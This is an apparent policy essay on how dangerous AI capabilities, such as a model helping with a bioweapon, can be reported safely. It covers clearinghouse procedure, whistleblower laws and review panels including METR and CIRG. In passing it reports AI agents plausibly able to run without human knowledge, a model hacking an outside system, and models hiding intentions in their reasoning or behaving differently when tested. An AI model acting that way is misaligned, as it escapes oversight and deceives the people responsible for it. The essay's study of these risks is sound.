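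O'Brien and colleagues propose giving known experts and testers an electronic signature that moves their reports to the front of the queue. This should cut the work considerably, and the virologist would benefit. But it could leave an unknown graduate student with a real finding at the back of a very long queue. The clearinghouse could reduce this risk by having someone check a random sample of the low-priority reports each week.

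**Assignment to a specialist (days 2 and 3).** The clearinghouse picks someone who knows the field, has security clearance and has no stake in the developer. There may be few such people. Hersman expects clearing private-sector staff to remain slow and the cleared group to stay small and limited to US citizens. If the only suitable virologist is on holiday, the report could wait a week, so the clearinghouse needs at least two people for each field. The reporter may not have clearance either, so if officials classify the finding, she may no longer be able to discuss her own discovery with them.

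The specialist should settle the legal questions, including export controls, before anyone transfers evidence. Otherwise, Hersman warns, a laboratory may find it safer to stay silent. Longpre and colleagues provide a useful precedent involving a different kind of illegal material. Their form has an early question about whether a report involves child sexual abuse images, which may be a crime even to possess. If it does, the form directs the person to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report. A clearinghouse could similarly ask whether the evidence might be export-controlled or classified, and then choose a lawful route. GZERO's *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD Office Sees the AI Threat* mentions an official recommendation to protect people from prosecution when they report vulnerabilities to the government, which would make it easier to answer that question honestly.

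**Transfer of the evidence (days 4 to 6).** The virologist hands over the transcript in person or through an encrypted system that the specialist has set up. She doesn't attach it to the original form, which several people may have read. The developer may not need a copy. If she tested the model on the developer's own system, the conversation is probably in its records, and she can give the date and session number instead.

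A clearinghouse that keeps every transcript will soon hold a collection of ways to misuse AI models. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that collecting flaws in one place creates a target for attackers. Their tool stores nothing by default, but each recipient then has its own copy, and the least secure recipient may be easier to steal from than a central store. For the virologist's report, the specialist could keep the only copy on a machine with no internet connection, while the clearinghouse keeps an index. The index needs protection too, because a thief could use a list of models with unfixed biological dangers to choose which ones to question first.

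The specialist may also conclude that the virologist is wrong. That conclusion is useful if it comes from reading the evidence, and it should go back to her with reasons so that she can reply. It could help to test a disputed claim without showing the method to more people, but such tests take time to arrange.

**Separate summaries (from day 7).** If the specialist confirms the danger, the clearinghouse writes a different summary for each body that must act. Intelligence agencies do something similar when they put a less secret version of a report below a "tear line" so that it can be shared more widely.

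| Recipient | What its summary contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The prompts, the correction and how she tested the model | The discussion of possible attackers |
| Other developers | The general kind of question to test, and how serious the answer was | The correction and the working prompts |
| The health department | The pathogen, the laboratory step and the countermeasures to check | The prompts and the model's name |
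| National security officials | The model's name, the release date and the likely attackers | The laboratory details |

None of these recipients needs the virologist's name. But the developer can probably work out who she is from the prompts, so the clearinghouse shouldn't promise her anonymity it can't provide, and she may need protection from retaliation.

Summaries can fail by saying too little. Another developer that learns only of "a biological concern" may run its usual tests, find nothing and relax. Summaries can also reveal more together than they do separately. Someone who obtains both the health department's and the security officials' summaries would know the model, the pathogen and the step, and would only have to ask the model about it after the release.

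With four recipients, each may assume that another is dealing with the problem. The working group's lead agency should write down who will do what by which date, starting with the developer's decision about the release. The developer may still disagree. O'Brien and colleagues found no clear way to settle a dispute between a company and its hired tester over how serious a finding is. A clearinghouse that can only forward messages couldn't settle one either. It would need legal power to delay the release, or a promise from the developer, made before any report arrived, to wait for the specialist's answer.

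The clearinghouse should also keep the virologist informed, even if it can say only that the developer has received the evidence and will decide by a certain date. If she has heard nothing by day 14, with a week left, she has a good reason to call a journalist.

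## Legal protection for people who report

Before the virologist calls a journalist, or even a government office, she has to consider what the developer could do to her. It could end her contract, warn other companies against hiring her, or sue her for breaking a confidentiality agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI in 2024, risked losing nearly $2 million in equity because he would not sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after media coverage, but the law had given him little protection.

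A report is a protected disclosure if the law forbids retaliation against the person who made it. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites a finding that whistleblowers in other industries uncover 40% of fraud, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. That finding concerns fraud, which is already illegal, but the virologist may have found something legal.

### What makes a disclosure protected

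Protection depends on who makes the report, what it concerns and who receives it. The person usually needs only a reasonable belief in what they report, meaning that someone with similar expertise could have believed the same. An honest mistake therefore doesn't forfeit protection. Under many laws, a worker who has suffered retaliation must first show that the report contributed to it. The employer must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have done the same without the report. A worker who wins may get the job back, lost pay and legal costs.

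The motive for a firing is often hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company says it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

No general federal law in the United States protects private-sector employees who report. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes federal laws that cover particular industries, such as railways and food, and state laws that fill some of the gaps. California's general law protects workers who report a violation of any law or regulation. Illinois and New York also protect workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, as the federal government does for its own employees.

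### Why a dangerous capability fits badly

A developer may break no law by releasing a model that can help someone make a biological weapon. The Institute for Law & AI gives an example close to the virologist's case. Internal tests show that a model gives extremely effective help to a would-be bioweapons maker, the company releases it anyway, and an employee tells the government. California's general whistleblower law would not protect that employee unless the release violated a law or regulation.

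The evidence may also be a trade secret. Since 2016, a federal law has given people immunity for disclosing trade secrets to officials or a lawyer, but only in confidence and only to report a suspected violation of law. It does not cover someone who reports a lawful danger. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) argues that trade secrecy conflicts with reporting less than companies suggest, because a finding of serious risk may not be a trade secret even if the testing method is. This argument helps with the first layers of a capability report, but less with the prompts and the transcript.

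Legislators wrote most whistleblower laws on the assumption that too few people would learn of the wrongdoing. When the evidence describes a hazardous AI capability, sending all of it to the wrong person is dangerous and could break export-control or secrecy laws. The Institute for Law & AI warns that an overly broad whistleblower law could endanger the public by protecting people who publish details that help others reproduce a dangerous capability.

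Testers have a further problem because finding dangers is their job. Ganz and Koch warn that an employer may argue that a tester who reported a danger was only doing that job, not whistleblowing. They want laws to protect such "duty speech" explicitly.

### Three sets of rules

California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, applies to the companies that train the largest models. AGORA's archive copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has the full text. The European Union's general whistleblower directive now covers the AI Act. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues have proposed the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the US Senate.

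| | California's SB 53 | EU rules | Proposed US act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may report** | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | People with a professional connection to the company, including contractors | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| **What they may report** | A specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a breach of the act | A breach of the AI Act | A breach of federal law, a security lapse, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger |
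| **To whom** | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company | The company, the authorities and, in some cases, the public | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or certain people inside the company |
| **Instructions for hazardous evidence** | None | A secure inbox, but no rules for hazardous content | None |

### California

SB 53 would not cover the virologist, because she is a contractor. An early draft covered contractors and unpaid advisers, which the Institute for Law & AI considered close to ideal. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

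An employee in a job the act covers could report her finding. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Expert-level help with a biological weapon is one of the listed causes. The definition excludes information that is publicly accessible in a similar form elsewhere. That exclusion makes sense, but to apply it, someone has to compare the model's answer with the published literature.

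Employees outside the safety jobs have some protection too. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so a release that violates the framework also violates the law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the act protects any employee who reports a violation of its requirements. But a vague framework is hard to violate. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, criticised an earlier suggestion to protect reports of risky conduct that violated company policy, because it would give companies a reason to adopt weaker policies. SB 53 creates a milder form of the same incentive where employees outside the safety jobs are concerned.

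Developers with revenue above $500 million must let covered employees report anonymously inside the company and must update them every month. If a release is three weeks away, the first update could come too late. The company must also share these disclosures every quarter with its officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing in the report. The act does not require the company to remove dangerous passages first, so the whole board could receive a transcript that only two specialists needed to read.

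Reports sent to the state are exempt from California's public records law. That would have addressed Stephen Arnon's worry that anyone could demand the botulinum sequence. But the act's strictest storage rule, which limits access to staff with a specific need to know, applies only to developers' summaries of the risks from using their models internally, not to reports from employees. The attorney general may forward employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, federal officials or other state agencies after "strongly" considering the risks to public safety and national security.

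The act has clearer rules for what companies publish. A developer may redact its safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could later check whether a redacted passage was hazardous or just embarrassing, though the act doesn't set up routine checks.

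The remedies are fairly strong. A court can order a company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees into silence. The act is weaker in its definitions, which are narrow. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the act did not apply when an OpenAI model hacked an outside system. New York and Illinois have since also passed laws on the most capable models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

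### The European Union

The European rules would probably cover the virologist if she tested a model for a company subject to the AI Act. The directive's protection has applied to reports of AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025). She would have to report a breach of the law, not just a danger. But the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so releasing a model with a known, unaddressed biological danger could well be a breach. If the company then punished her, it would have to prove that it had another reason.

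The European AI Office opened its own reporting tool in November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers can use it (Pingen 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can stay anonymous, upload documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). An academic with no connection to the company has to use a separate form and give their name (European Commission, *AI Act Complaints Tool*).

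The inbox protects the sender's identity and the file in transit to the office. The Commission's page has no advice about files that are dangerous to read, and the upload button encourages people to attach everything at once. A careful reporter could instead use the inbox for staged intake, uploading the transcript only once a biologist is ready to read it.

Speed is also a problem. Ganz and Koch note that the directive requires an acknowledgement within seven days and substantive feedback within three months. The virologist could get her acknowledgement two weeks before the release but wait until two months after it for an answer.

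### The proposed federal act

The Senate bill dates from May 2025. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote. If the current Congress doesn't pass the proposal by early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

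The bill would cover the virologist as an independent contractor. It would not clearly cover an employee of an outside evaluation group, because that person does not work for the developer. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, propose covering anyone a developer has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement. This would be a large improvement, since outside testers make many of the reports that matter most here.

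The paper also criticises the words "failure to appropriately respond". A whistleblower would have to reasonably believe both that the danger exists and that the company's response is inadequate, and the company could point to almost any response in its defence. If the virologist writes to the government on the day she tells the developer, her protection is doubtful because the developer has not yet had time to respond. The phrase does encourage people to tell the developer first, but an explicit rule could do that better, for example by requiring them to notify the developer and wait a few days when the release date permits.

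The bill protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, and the virologist could hardly be expected to work out alone whether sending her transcript is lawful. If it turned out to be export-controlled or classified, sending it to the wrong office might be unlawful, and she could lose her protection even though she was trying to help.

The bill offers reinstatement, double back pay and damages, and a company could not make workers sign these rights away. Complaints would go first to the Labor Department under the procedure used in aviation, which has a discouraging record. Wilson and colleagues describe the complaint of John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower, which took investigators nearly four years. Further delays took another three years, and he died with the case unresolved. The bill would let people go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. But it doesn't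 mention equity, which makes up 44 to 57% of engineers' pay at Anthropic in the self-reported figures that Gitau and colleagues cite. It also doesn't protect foreign workers whose visas depend on their employer.

The bill does not specify how to send or store hazardous evidence. It would protect a report to any member of Congress, but few of those 535 offices have anywhere safe to keep a transcript containing hazardous biological details. Bullock and Arnold recommended a secure government hotline with set procedures for receiving and sharing sensitive reports. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that, if companies fear for their trade secrets, a law could protect only reports made to such an office. This would reduce leaks, but people whose reports the office ignored would have no other protected way to report. It would be safer to let people tell several bodies about the danger and require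 them to send the details to only one.

The virologist can already do something like this. Neither SB 53 nor the Senate bill requires a person to attach evidence, so a short message with no dangerous details can qualify for protection if the belief behind it is reasonable. The details may still come out in court. To show that her belief was reasonable, she might have to explain, in front of the developer's lawyers and expert witnesses, why the correction works. Judges can seal such evidence, but neither text requires them to.

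### The route for classified information

US intelligence agencies have long had a similar problem, since an employee who reports wrongdoing in a secret programme may have to describe the programme. Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, employees and contractors can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an official who investigates the agency from within. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible, and if it is, the agency head has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee can still go to the committees, but must first notify the agency head and follow instructions for contacting the committees securely. The law does not protect employees or contractors who go to the press.

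This route has what the three AI laws lack, which is a short list of recipients with clearance and a rule for reaching them safely. It is fast on paper, too. Fourteen days and seven days make exactly three weeks, so a complaint on the virologist's timetable would reach Congress on the day of the release. (She couldn't use it herself, because she doesn't work for an intelligence agency.)

In practice, the people named in a complaint can obstruct it. In August 2019 an inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine urgent and credible. The acting director of national intelligence did not send it to Congress within the required seven days, after Justice Department lawyers advised that it didn't meet the legal definition of an "urgent concern". Congress received it in late September, after a public row of a kind that most complaints don't cause. Trump dismissed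 the inspector general the next April.

The record on reprisals is also poor. Thomas Drake, an official at the National Security Agency, took his concerns about a surveillance programme to the Defense Department's inspector general and to congressional staff. He later spoke to a newspaper reporter, and in 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten felonies. They dropped all ten the next year, when he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. The Daily Beast reported in 2018 on an unfinished official review of 190 reprisal complaints at six agencies. The agencies had found in favour of the whistleblower once, and that case took 742 days. One success in 190 is hard to explain by weak complaints alone, especially when the agencies were judging themselves. Whistleblowers in this system generally can't take a reprisal claim to an ordinary court, an option the Senate bill would provide.

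A private channel for AI warnings could copy the secure handling without the rest. It would need deadlines that the developer cannot extend and a right of appeal to someone neither the developer nor the agency can fire.

### Going to journalists and the public

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity while many AI risks are not yet regulated. They asked companies to let people raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They accepted that once such a process existed, people should try it first and avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, but they wanted to keep the freedom to go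 public until then.

Some insiders doubt that the official routes work. In a survey quoted by Wilson and colleagues, one AI employee thought that anonymous disclosure to journalists might be the most effective way to raise urgent concerns, but would have preferred a structured channel. Publicity can move politicians. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, relays a report that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic was the main reason for a bipartisan Senate safety bill.

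Wilson and colleagues would let whistleblowers share trade secrets only with oversight bodies, not with the public. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure of unclassified information if earlier reports had failed, if the danger was imminent and serious, or if official channels were futile or likely to lead to retaliation. Ganz and Koch also worked on that proposal, but in their own guide, published the same month, they advise against protecting public disclosure because such protection would be unprecedented in the United States.

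The case of Robert MacLean, a US air marshal, is a partial precedent. In 2003 he told a reporter that the government was about to take marshals off certain overnight flights during a hijacking alert. Members of Congress protested, and the government reversed the decision. It later fired MacLean for revealing sensitive security information. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the law protecting federal whistleblowers could cover him, because an agency regulation, not a statute, had forbidden the disclosure. Employees of private AI companies have no equivalent federal protection.

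The EU's whistleblower directive already protects some public disclosures, on conditions much like those of Gitau and colleagues. It shields people from liability only for information they reasonably thought was necessary to reveal the breach. Someone who published the virologist's whole transcript would have trouble meeting that test.

### Protecting the warning but not the method

A middle rule would protect public statements about whether a capability exists and how severe it is, but not about how to get or use it. On day 14, the virologist could tell a journalist that a model due out in a week gives expert help with a biological weapon, and that the developer has known for two weeks. She could not hand over the prompts or the correction. The rule would do little to protect her unless it overrode her confidentiality agreement.

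A rule that protected naming the company would have helped David Relman, who could not say whose chatbot he had tested. Readers and regulators could then have asked the company what it had fixed. Naming a model is riskier after its release, because anyone can query it. The rule could therefore always protect naming the company, but protect naming a released model only after the developer has had a short time to add a safeguard.

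The distinction fails in cases like MacLean's, where an attacker needed no method to exploit the news that certain flights would have no marshals. The same is true of a few AI findings, such as a simple flaw that anyone could find once they knew which product had it. An exception for these cases is reasonable, but the developer shouldn't decide when it applies, and officials shouldn't be able to create an exception after the disclosure. The government formally designated MacLean's information as sensitive three years after he disclosed it.

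The virologist might also misjudge what she can safely say. It is probably safe to say that the model corrects a common laboratory mistake but unsafe to name the step, and a journalist's follow-up questions will push her to name it. If people lost all protection over one careless phrase, a sensible person would stay silent. The law could instead protect anyone who reasonably believed that a statement contained no usable method, as it already protects people who are honestly mistaken about a danger. It could also let her have an independent biologist check the wording confidentially, and allow her to publish if she gets no answer within two days.

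The developer could deny a statement like this, and she could not publicly disprove the denial without revealing the method. But she could say which independent body holds her evidence, and journalists could ask that body whether she is right.

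## Review by outsiders who see the withheld material

A body that holds the virologist's evidence can tell a journalist whether the virologist is right only if someone there has read and understood the correction. In a restricted-access review, outsiders see the withheld material and publish only their conclusions. Everyone else needs good reasons to trust the reviewers, because they can't check those conclusions against the material.

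Most of the reasons to trust a review panel come from its rules. If the developer picks the members, it can pick friendly ones. Whoever sets the agenda can leave out an awkward question or invite experts from only one side. The members need to read enough to reach a conclusion, and they need permission to publish it even if the developer dislikes it. If a panel reports only its majority view, readers can't tell how close the decision was. Even a good panel may have no effect if nobody has to follow its advice.

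### The NSABB and the charge of a stacked meeting

Federal officials controlled most of these choices for the NSABB. The health secretary renewed HHS's *Charter, National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity* (2012) five days after the board's second H5N1 vote. Under the charter, the secretary appoints up to 25 voting members and names the chair. Members serve as individual experts in fields such as virology, bioethics and law enforcement, and need at least a Secret clearance. Officials from 15 federal agencies also take part but can't vote. An NIH employee approves every agenda, attends every meeting and can adjourn it if that is in the public interest.

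NIH, which ran the board's meetings, had also funded the H5N1 research, as its director acknowledged in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins* (Collins 2012). It therefore had a stake in the papers under review.

The March 2012 meeting was closed. The members read the revised papers, questioned both authors and heard a classified briefing. Afterwards, NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) set out the minority's reasons as well as the majority's. This was a strength, because people who couldn't see the papers learned that a third of the board dissented on one of them, and why. But the board could only advise, and CIDRAP quotes NIH's director as saying the health secretary would make the final recommendation.

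Two weeks after the vote, a six-page letter from Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, leaked to the press. He wrote to NIH that the agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", although he did not suggest a sinister motive. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) describes his main complaints. (Osterholm directed the research centre that publishes CIDRAP News.)

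- The experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the experiments did similar research themselves, so the board's decision would affect their own work.
- Nobody from frontline H5N1 surveillance spoke, although better surveillance was a main argument for publication.
- Nobody presented data on whether the mutations would help in developing vaccines or drugs.
- The classified briefing was "useless" and ignored the risk that irresponsible researchers would copy the work in unsafe laboratories.

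Amy Patterson, the NIH official who had received the letter, rejected the charge. According to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), she replied that NIH had sent members a draft agenda eight days before the meeting and could find no comments from Osterholm. She wrote that an Agriculture Department official and a senior World Health Organization official had represented surveillance, and that the board's own members were the impartial experts. She couldn't discuss the classified briefing, but said many members had found it "thorough and helpful".

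Maher reports in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* that Osterholm said he had recommended disinterested experts whom NIH did not invite. But Patterson wrote that NIH had received no such suggestions from him. Old emails might show who is right, but outsiders have no way to judge a secret briefing.

Patterson's point about the draft agenda is fair, though eight days is not long to find another expert for a closed meeting. The 12 to 6 vote shows that the meeting did not silence the critics. The meeting may still have swayed undecided members, and three changed votes would have produced a tie. NIH could have avoided much of the argument by letting the board choose its own witnesses, but the conflict of interest would have remained, because the people who know most about making flu viruses spread usually do that work themselves. A panel on AI would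 have the same problem if the best judges of a model's answers worked for developers.

Officials could also choose not to convene the board. Reuters reported in August 2014 that NIH had held only one NSABB meeting, in November 2012, since the H5N1 decision, although the charter called for about two a year. Osterholm said NIH had cancelled three telephone meetings at the last minute. In July 2014 NIH told 11 of the 23 voting members that it was replacing them.

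NIH called this routine rotation, and CIDRAP News' *Wholesale roster change coming for US biosecurity board* confirms that the 11 were the last original members and had served well beyond their first terms. David Relman, one of the 11, had "some suspicion" that members' opinions had played a part but no objective evidence. Paul Keim, another departing member, rejected that idea. Rotation plausibly explains the departures, but it doesn't explain 20 months without a meeting. NIH said it had not needed the board. Greg Koblentz, a biodefence expert at George Mason University, told Reuters that ideally an advisory body should not report to the organisation it oversees. At the least, a panel should be able to call its own meetings.

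The NSABB would be a weak choice for the virologist today. NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* page lists five voting members and no meeting since November 2024. The board's charter provided for four full-time staff in 2012, but only one-fifth of a full-time position in 2024. NIH has asked the board for advice on testing AI models for dangerous biological abilities and on sharing the results responsibly, but the page lists no report on either subject.

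### The Cryptography Incident Review Group

In November 2026 a group of cryptographers took two weeks to review a set of AI-found results about lattice cryptography, a leading way to protect data against future quantum computers. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and lattice cryptography relies on problems about these grids that seem hard even for a quantum computer. Some systems, including two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use structured lattices, which are more efficient but may give an attacker more to exploit.

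On 16 November Anthropic sent its results to several members of what became known as the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). It also sent drafts to the US government, according to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026). The papers and CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) came out on 30 November.

The most prominent result was a quantum attack on some structured-lattice problems that runs in quasi-polynomial time. If each structured component has size *n* and the number of components is fixed, the running time grows roughly like *n*<sup>log *n*</sup>, much more slowly than exponentially. If it were exactly *n*<sup>log₂ *n*</sup>, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 would multiply it by 2<sup>17</sup>, or about 131,000, whereas a running time of 2<sup>*n*</sup> would grow by a factor of 2<sup>256</sup>. However,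 the standards keep *n* at 256 and gain security by adding components, which also increases the computation the new attack needs.

CIRG concluded that breaking the standards with this attack would take vastly more computation than with earlier attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. Even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions. Besides reading Anthropic's drafts, the group used AI models to help improve the attack before estimating how much computation it needs. CIRG expected further improvements soon and could not say whether they would threaten real systems. It advised continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, using the highest security level each application can support, and developing alternatives based on different mathematics.

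The group also asked AI laboratories to share what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. A failed attack is weak evidence of a system's strength after a week of computing, but it is reassuring after a year of serious effort. Cryptographers don't get this information if a laboratory publishes only its successes.

Outsiders know less about CIRG itself. Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that its 21 members come from universities, research institutions and industry in the United States, Europe and Asia, and serve in a personal capacity. At launch, CIRG's website did not explain how it would choose cases or publish findings, or whether it had any formal authority. Steve Weis, who announced CIRG online, works at Anthropic, but he said the group was independent of the company.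 The assessment records no vote or dissent, and since Anthropic had written only to "several of us", readers can't tell how many of the 21 had checked the results.

Rumours about broken encryption were already spreading that weekend, and news of the panel of cryptographers encouraged more speculation before anyone had published a result. This is the kind of attention hazard Bostrom describes. A permanent panel that met every month, whether or not it had urgent business, would reveal less.

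CIRG's conclusions were easy to test because Anthropic published the papers. The next day the security company Trail of Bits posted *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), which also concluded that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography. The two weeks of private review therefore mainly ensured that a sober assessment was ready when the papers came out. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had followed a similar but less formal process for an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. Its researchers consulted academics and told the scheme's designers before publishing. CIRG's assessment does not cover the separate weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported to the US government without publishing their methods. If a panel reviewed those, readers could not check its verdict in the same way.

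### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In 2025, Anthropic gave much more information to METR, the evaluator that had to rely on OpenAI's assurance about its own internal results. Anthropic had written a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own. Although the report did not cover help with biological weapons, the review is a useful precedent for the virologist because METR read the withheld passages and published an opinion on whether Anthropic was right to withhold them.

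METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what a small team of its staff could see. They had the report with and without redactions, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from earlier tests, and written and spoken answers to their questions. They assessed the redactions on four points:

1. what kind of material Anthropic had removed, and how much
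2. whether its public reasons for removing it were sound
3. whether the redactions struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's
4. whether anything hidden affected METR's disagreements with the report.

METR found the redactions small and justified by the risk of misuse or by commercial sensitivity. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, so readers knew that nothing had been removed without a mark. METR asked for a public summary of some redacted evidence about how the models differed in capability, because its own conclusion relied on that evidence. Anthropic added details to the final version. A reviewer can often improve a redacted document in this way without revealing the withheld material.

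The review also led to changes in the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 23 problems, six of them significant. Anthropic addressed many of METR's points before METR published the review, which lists 12 problems, three of them significant. Overall, METR agreed that the risk was low.

The review was less independent than the criticism suggests. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic checked the review before publication. METR says that Anthropic changed nothing, and that METR understood the check as a way to catch confidential information, not to approve conclusions. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to its checklist of assumptions or verify the company's estimates of the computing power used in training. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen those answers, but interviewed only one before publication.

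METR did more of these reviews in 2026, and some were harsher. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined five redactions in a report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that revealing any of them would harm Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much about the risk. But it thought that Anthropic could release part of one passage with little harm, and that a redaction made for "public safety reasons" also protected the company's operational security. METR did not check whether Anthropic should have published the other information it had shared with METR privately.

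METR again agreed that the risk was very low, but it disagreed with the reasoning on two major points. It doubted how well Anthropic's tests could detect bad behaviour if the model knew it was being tested, and it found little convincing evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the original report and a revised draft, so readers could see what it had criticised before Anthropic made changes. This is a good practice for any reviewer who comments on drafts, because otherwise a developer can fix the worst problems without the public learning of them.

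In May 2026 METR (2026) went further and said that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, which was that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a less capable model automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of employees and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

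In the largest exercise so far, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence it could release, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. Even with this approval step, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives the unwelcome conclusion that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on a small scale without human knowledge.

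METR also told readers in the report that, except where it noted otherwise, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. This lets readers know whether they have seen the main evidence or are relying on METR's judgment of material they can't see. Other panels could copy this short statement.

### How the three compare

| | NSABB, March 2012 | CIRG, November 2026 | METR, 2025 review |
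|---|---|---|---|
| **Independence** | The health secretary chose the members, and NIH, which had funded the research, approved the agenda | Members served in a personal capacity, but nobody has explained how the group chose them or chooses cases | A separate organisation, but Anthropic controlled access and checked the text before publication |
| **Speed** | A two-day meeting, about three months after the board's first advice | Two weeks | About ten weeks |
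| **Expertise** | Broad, from virology to law and security | Deep, in one field | Testing AI models and assessing safety arguments |
| **Power** | Advice to the government | No stated authority | None over Anthropic's decisions |

Only CIRG's pace would fit within the virologist's three weeks, and CIRG had an easier job in one respect, because cryptographers can check a proof at a desk. Another virologist might recognise at once that the correction is right, but if not, somebody would have to test it in a laboratory, which could take longer than three weeks.

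Her panel would also need a different mix of people. A virologist can judge the correction, an AI evaluator can judge whether the model gives it reliably, and a security specialist can judge who might use it. METR's staff would be well qualified for the second task but not necessarily the first. Three to five people could cover all three tasks while keeping the number of readers small. Somebody other than the developer should choose them in advance.

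None of the three bodies could stop a release or a publication. When METR published its first review of the Opus 4.6 report, the model had been public for weeks, and METR counted the lack of major incidents in that time as evidence of safety. That was reasonable for judging a released model, but such evidence can't help a developer decide whether to release one. The panel would have more power if the developer promised to wait for its answer. The promise would need a time limit, such as 14 days, so that a slow panel couldn't block a release indefinitely.

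### Evidence that a panel never sees

A panel that gets its evidence from the developer can't know what the developer left out. METR's experience suggests this is a serious objection. In 2025 Anthropic told METR that its training had put only negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. This mattered because such pressure can teach a model to hide bad intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR's persistence led Anthropic to find a mistake it had missed, but METR can't tell how many mistakes remain in matters it didn't ask about.

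The objection is weaker when the evidence can be checked without trusting its source. If Anthropic's proof of the lattice attack had a gap, a competent cryptographer could find it. But CIRG had to rely on Anthropic's statement that the company had found no better attack using ordinary computers. The details of failed attempts that the group requested would help, though a laboratory could still leave some out.

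Specific written assurances make it harder for a company to leave something out by honest mistake. In its checklist, METR asked Anthropic to confirm, among other things, that METR had all the information researchers would consider essential for judging the upper limit of the model's dangerous autonomous abilities. METR also asked that Anthropic's employees be able to read the company's answers. The people most likely to recognise a deliberate lie would then see it, although they would need a safe way to tell METR.

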